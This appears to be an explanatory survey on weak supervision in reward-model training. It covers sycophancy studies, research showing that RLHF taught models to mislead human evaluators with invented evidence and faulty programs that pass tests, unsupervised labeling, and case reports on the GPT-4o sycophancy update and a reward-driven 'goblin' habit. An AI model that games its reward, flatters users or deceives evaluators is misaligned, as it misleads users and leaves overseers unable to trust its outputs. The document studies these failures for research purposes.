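Two papers from 2026 suggest that preference labels are a smaller cause of sycophancy than researchers often assumed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open model families (SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu). It attributes most of the sycophancy to pre-training and supervised fine-tuning and gives preference training a secondary role.

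*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the labels in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and a third dataset, Community Alignment, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This finding weakens the earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, because matching a user's beliefs isn't sycophantic when the user is right. The finding doesn't explain the best-of-n result, which measured truthfulness. Labelers probably share a preference for agreement, but its strength seems to depend on the topic, the user and the instructions.

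### When training makes answers harder to judge

A labeler's accuracy, which the examples so far treat as fixed, can fall when a policy trained on human preferences learns to write answers that people misjudge more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the policy, Llama-2-7B (now an old model), against two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of such arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on whether a program passed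 the two easiest tests for its problem.

That reward imitated how people checked programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. The programs' actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

After training, 35 people judged the answers about passages and 10 students judged the programs. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and they didn't know whether each one came from the model before or after RLHF. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers people accepted, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

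| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. With the first reward model, they did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

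When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers and misled people much less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

These results show why human approval can be a poor standard for a reward model. If the reward model and the evaluators make the same mistakes, a policy can exploit those mistakes, and both the model's scores and the evaluators' ratings will rise. The evaluators were right on only 57% to 59% of the passage questions even before RLHF, so the study is a fair example of weak supervision by people. More time or better tools might have made the evaluators harder to mislead, but the researchers tested only one level of skill and one time limit for each task.

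### Finding labels without human judges

If people share errors that a strong model could avoid, one option is to leave their labels out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For preference pairs, it works as follows:

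1. Give random labels to about eight pairs.
2. Pick another pair, show the model the pairs labeled so far, and take the label to which it gives the higher probability.
3. Remove any contradictions. If one label makes A better than B and another makes B better than A, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the new label if it raises the score of the whole set. If it lowers the score, keep it only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on.
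5. Repeat, sometimes returning to pairs that already have labels so that the search can correct early mistakes.
6. Train a reward model on the final labels.

The score of a set of labels is

score = α · (sum over pairs of log P(label | pair, all other labeled pairs)) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability, and α sets its weight. With 100 pairs and random labels, the model gives each label a probability of about 50%, and the sum is 100 × log 0.5 = −69. If the labels consistently favor the more helpful answer, the model may use that pattern to predict each label with a probability of 90%, which raises the sum to −11. The penalty for contradictions keeps the search from giving every pair the same label, which would be useless. Without the penalty, the search almost always did this on the preference data.

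The table shows the accuracy of models trained on ICM's labels. The model was Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B for at least the chat answers and misconceptions.

| Task | Standard | ICM labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two chat answers | Majority of four people | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
| Correctness of mathematics solutions | Reference solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
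| Truth of answers about common misconceptions | Correct answers | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | Authors' own information | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

Only the first row tests a preference reward model. It predicted the majority choice of four people 2.5 points more accurately than a model trained on human labels, although it had seen no human labels for the task. The lead is modest, because with 933 test pairs each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The human-labeled training set also had just 2,048 pairs, each labeled by one person. More labels could have narrowed the difference by canceling out more of the independent errors.

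The blog task is the clearest case of a model judging better than people. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on test pairs, 20 points below the model. Wen and colleagues chose the task because language models are unusually good at it, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model will judge ordinary answers better than people do.

ICM's labels also worked better than correct labels to which the researchers had added random errors at the same rate. In the 2023 experiment on science questions, a student easily filtered out random errors but kept systematic ones. The results may differ partly because of the amount of data, since the newer test put the labels in the model's prompt, which fit only about 160 preference pairs. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels also fit the model's own understanding of the task better.

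The researchers then used a version of ICM at Anthropic to have the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. A separate reward model, from the production training of Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers think the human labels were more accurate.

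This compares policies, so it doesn't show which reward model was more accurate. The evaluator was also a learned reward model, and the study of misled evaluators shows how a flawed judge can mistake a persuasive answer for a good one. A better test would be to have experts rate the two assistants, with enough time to check the assistants' claims.

ICM can't find a preference that the pretrained model has no basis for predicting. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun and labeled poems containing the word "sun" as better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the unlabeled poems indicated this preference. The same would be true of many real preferences that differ between people or organizations, so a reward model trained without human labels avoids the labelers' errors but also misses these preferences.

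A second danger is that a wrong pattern may be easier to predict than the right one. In the example with 100 pairs, suppose that labels marking the longer answer as better are so regular that the model gives each a probability of 95%. The sum is then −5, higher than the −11 for labels marking the more helpful answer as better, so the search would select the wrong labels. Whether this happens depends on which pattern pre-training has made more prominent.

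*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for why such methods can work. It treats coherence as a form of regularization, meaning a preference for simpler explanations that keeps a model from overfitting its labels. The simplest set of behaviors is the one to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide for this purpose because it has learned from the largest sample of data. This argument supports using the model's predictions to fill in missing labels, but coherence alone can't correct a mistake that is common in the pretraining data.

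The results are also relevant to Wen and colleagues' 2026 project with AI agents, where label correction failed on production data because the base model barely favored either answer. Llama models asked without examples were often no better than chance on the first three tasks in the table, but did far better with ICM. Showing a base model many labeled pairs at once may bring out preferences that a single question doesn't.

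### Reward models trained on easy problems

Another way to avoid labelers' shared errors is to ask people only about problems they can judge well. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) assumes that human labels are good on easy problems and trains reward models only on those labels. Some of these models score only a solution's final outcome, while others score each step. The reward models then score a policy's attempts at harder problems, either to choose among many attempts or to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

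A smaller version of the PIN question shows how this could help. A person asked how many two-digit codes have no repeated digit can list all 100 codes from 00 to 99, cross out the ten with a repeated digit, and get the answer, 90. The list also shows that a code can begin with zero. A reward model trained on such questions could learn this and apply it to four-digit or eight-digit codes, which would be tedious to list. The weak judge who preferred the longer, wrong answer to the original question would then not have to label that question.

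The approach assumes that the same standards apply to easy and hard answers, instead of assuming that people can judge the hard ones. This is reasonable in much of mathematics, where a step that is valid in a short proof is also valid in a long one. It is less safe when hard problems bring new kinds of error. For example, short programs rarely fail because two distant parts rely on different assumptions, so a reward model trained on them may never learn to detect this.

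Some later evidence on code comes from the same project with AI agents. The training problems were easy to medium, and one of the test sets ranged from medium-hard to very hard. The agents' best method recovered only half as much of the gap on code as on mathematics. Some of the shortfall may be due to bad labels and not to the jump in difficulty, because the labels came from a weak model and not from people who could judge the easy problems reliably. Researchers could measure the effect of difficulty alone by training one reward model on correct labels for easy programs and another on correct labels for hard ones, then testing both on hard programs.

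## Reports from full-scale training

Developers have trained large assistants with smaller or older judges since at least 2022. They describe this mostly in technical reports and incident accounts, written to explain their products rather than to test weak supervision.

### One small reward model for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. The largest policy was about 29 times the size of the reward model.

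One reason for using a 6B reward model was to save compute. The reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, uses four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a value function that predicts how much reward an answer will earn. At 175 billion parameters each, the four would total 700 billion. With a 6B reward model and value function, the total falls to 362 billion.

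The other reason was that training a 175B reward model could be unstable, which made it a worse starting point for the value function. Larger reward models could predict held-out human choices better, but in preliminary experiments the 6B models led to "equally strong" policies. Ouyang and colleagues give no scores or policy sizes for those experiments, so it isn't clear how closely the policies matched.

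Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time over those of the original GPT-3, and 71% of the time over those of GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. Some of that gain came from supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers before reinforcement learning, but the result still shows a reward model can help train a much larger policy. The reward model was weak only in size, however, because it learned from people who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The result therefore provides little evidence about what happens when people can't judge the answers.

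### Reward models that know what the policy knows

A small reward model may have learned fewer facts than the policy it scores. Meta tried to avoid this in *Llama 2* (2023) by starting its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, so that they would have the same knowledge from pre-training. Meta warned that a mismatch in knowledge could lead the reward model to favor hallucinations, which are false claims that a model generates.

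For example, suppose a user asks when an obscure bridge opened, and the policy can either invent a year or admit that it doesn't know. The reward model gives 0 to the admission, 1 to a year it can't fault and −2 to a year it recognizes as wrong. If it recognizes a share k of the invented years, inventing one earns an average of

(1 − k) · 1 + k · (−2) = 1 − 3k

If the reward model recognizes half of the invented years as false, they receive an average reward of −0.5, and training teaches the policy to admit ignorance. If it recognizes only a fifth, the average is +0.4, and the policy learns to make up years. A reward model with too little knowledge can also mistake a true answer for a false one and give it a lower score.

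Starting both models from the same checkpoint helps only with facts that the checkpoint contains. If the bridge's opening date isn't in it, the reward model has to learn to give lower scores to precise claims that it can't confirm. The reward model may also fail to use facts it does contain, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 when its prompt included no request for truthful answers. Meta presents the shared starting point as a design choice rather than an experimental result.

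Meta also kept its reward models up to date with the policy. It collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and gathered new ones with the latest chat models before each round of training. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness test pairs, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4, a more capable model in general. As in the online experiments with small judges, training on the right comparisons seems to have mattered more than general ability.

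Larger reward models were more accurate with the same amount of data, and Meta expected any gain in accuracy to carry over directly to the policy. But Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) that a higher score on reward-model benchmarks doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy. The two views are partly compatible because Meta tested its reward models on answers from the chat models it was training, which the public benchmarks don't include.

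### An older judge with a reference answer

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using a model from the previous generation, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as a judge in the last stage of training the largest Qwen3 models. The Qwen team used rewards for more than 20 kinds of task in this stage. Some came from fixed rules, such as whether an answer had the required format. Others came from the judge, which compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. For requests without a reference, the team used a reward model trained on human preferences.

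The finished policy beat the older judge on 22 of 23 benchmarks even with its reasoning mode switched off. The table shows four of the 23 benchmarks, including IFEval, the one exception.

| Test | Judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | Policy (Qwen3-235B-A22B), reasoning off | Policy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.0 | 62.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 18.9 | 40.1 | 85.7 |
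| Arena-Hard, difficult user requests | 81.2 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 84.1 | 83.2 | 83.4 |

The judge was weaker than the policy but not clearly smaller. The policy has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, while the judge uses all 72 billion of its parameters. Parameter counts alone can therefore be a poor guide to which model is weaker.

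A reference answer makes judging much easier. In the PIN example, a judge that can't do the counting can still check that 5,040 matches the reference and 4,536 doesn't. The judge only has to be able to compare two answers, but someone or something else has to supply the correct reference.

The Qwen team relied even more on checkable answers in an earlier reasoning stage. It trained the policy on 3,995 problems, each paired with a way to verify the answer, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. The team argues that well-designed rules can assess answers precisely and prevent reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in its reward, but this depends on how much the rules cover. In the study of misled evaluators, a reward for passing the two easiest tests led to faulty programs that people often accepted.

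### Rubrics and self-judging

For tasks without a single correct answer, developers and researchers have turned to rubrics, which break one hard judgment into several easier ones. A rubric for the PIN question might have the judge check whether the answer allows a leading zero and whether it excludes repeated digits. A weak judge that picks the longer answer overall might still get both checks right.

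*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing rubrics on expert knowledge and giving factual correctness more weight than style. A judge should be able to check each item without outside information, and some items should penalize common mistakes. The rubric's writer then has to supply much of the knowledge that the judge would otherwise need. If the rubric leaves out an important fault, a better judge can't fully make up for the omission. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric training tended to produce answers that looked worse when judged without the rubric, and that a stronger judge reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

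Moonshot AI used its open model Kimi K2 as both policy and judge. On tasks whose answers a program can't check, such as writing a research report, K2 scores its own work against rubrics. This takes Meta's idea further, since the judge has all of the policy's knowledge, but it also means the judge shares the policy's errors. If K2 had learned that a PIN can't begin with zero, it would probably approve its own wrong answer.

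OpenAI came closest to describing weak-to-strong training in a released model in its *GPT-4.5 System Card* of February 2025. In it, OpenAI says that new techniques for training larger models "with data derived from smaller models" made GPT-4.5 easier to steer, better at understanding nuance and more natural in conversation. The data could have been preference labels from a small judge, pairs of answers like those that Olmo 3's developers used, or something else. OpenAI also scaled up pre-training for GPT-4.5, which could have produced some of the same improvements.

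### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's main explanation of how an update made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

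Changes that seem harmless alone can have a large effect together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy starts out equally likely to give a candid or a flattering answer, and the total reward favors the candid one by 0.25. With β = 0.1, the best policy flatters 8% of the time. One change that shifts the reward by 0.1 toward flattery raises this to 18%, an increase that a test could easily miss. Three such changes raise it to 62%, because the total reward now favors flattery.

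OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, the people who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

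OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the user trial had gone well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and usage, which partly repeated the signal the model had trained on. An answer that got an undeserved thumbs-up in training would probably get one in the trial too.

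Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future releases over behavior problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

The case resembles overoptimization in that users' approval held up while the answers got worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy similarly, as exploiting evaluators' quirks to look better without being better. But OpenAI published no overoptimization curves like those from experiments with gold reward models, so there is no evidence that the update was good early in training and became worse later. Its explanation is at least as consistent with a badly chosen mix of rewards. In the example above, changing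 the rewards changes the best policy without any extra optimization. The distinction matters because stopping earlier can limit overoptimization but won't correct a reward that favors flattery from the start.

Users' ratings are also a different kind of weak signal from a small model's labels. A user may know which answer feels better, but not whether following the advice will turn out well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

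Changes other than the ratings may have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Its explanation was an early assessment. Neither account describes a training run with the other changes but not the new reward. Such a run would show how much the ratings mattered.

### A reward that favored goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI later traced a stranger habit to a particular reward. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. By the time of GPT-5.4, the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in ChatGPT's other responses.

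OpenAI compared answers containing the word "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to score the answers with these words higher. This evidence is better than the evidence in the GPT-4o case because the answers were to the same tasks, so the type of request is less likely to explain the difference.

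The habit then spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI also found the words in many examples in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It suspects a feedback loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training examples that strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

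OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding tool. The effects of a small error in a reward can therefore persist in later models after developers remove the reward. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of model or rule produced the nerdiness score, so this isn't evidence that a weak grader caused the habit. A capable grader asked to reward playful language might also have given high scores to responses that mentioned goblins.

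### Comparisons without a control run

To measure the effect of a weak judge, a developer would have to train the same policy twice and change only the judge. This is expensive at full scale, and released models usually combine many changes. For example, Qwen3's final training stage used three kinds of reward at once, so the policy's good results don't show how well the older judge worked. Anthropic made a direct comparison when it tested corrected weak labels in Claude Sonnet 4's training system, but the difference was within the noise.

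*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with such a control. The researchers trained the same policy on science questions with two judges. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the policy's score by 0.362, to 0.594. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that used a probe produced a policy with a higher score. Accuracy on fixed answers didn't fully predict which judge would train the better policy. The judges differed in type as well as size, so the result doesn't show that smaller judges are better, but it does show that inferring a reward's usefulness from model size could be misleading.

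Developers also choose what to disclose. They have a commercial reason to describe techniques that worked, but little reason to publish failures they caught before release. Both of OpenAI's detailed accounts concern habits that users could see, such as flattery and unusually frequent mentions of goblins. If a judge rewarded false claims that neither it nor users could detect, there might be no complaints to prompt an investigation.
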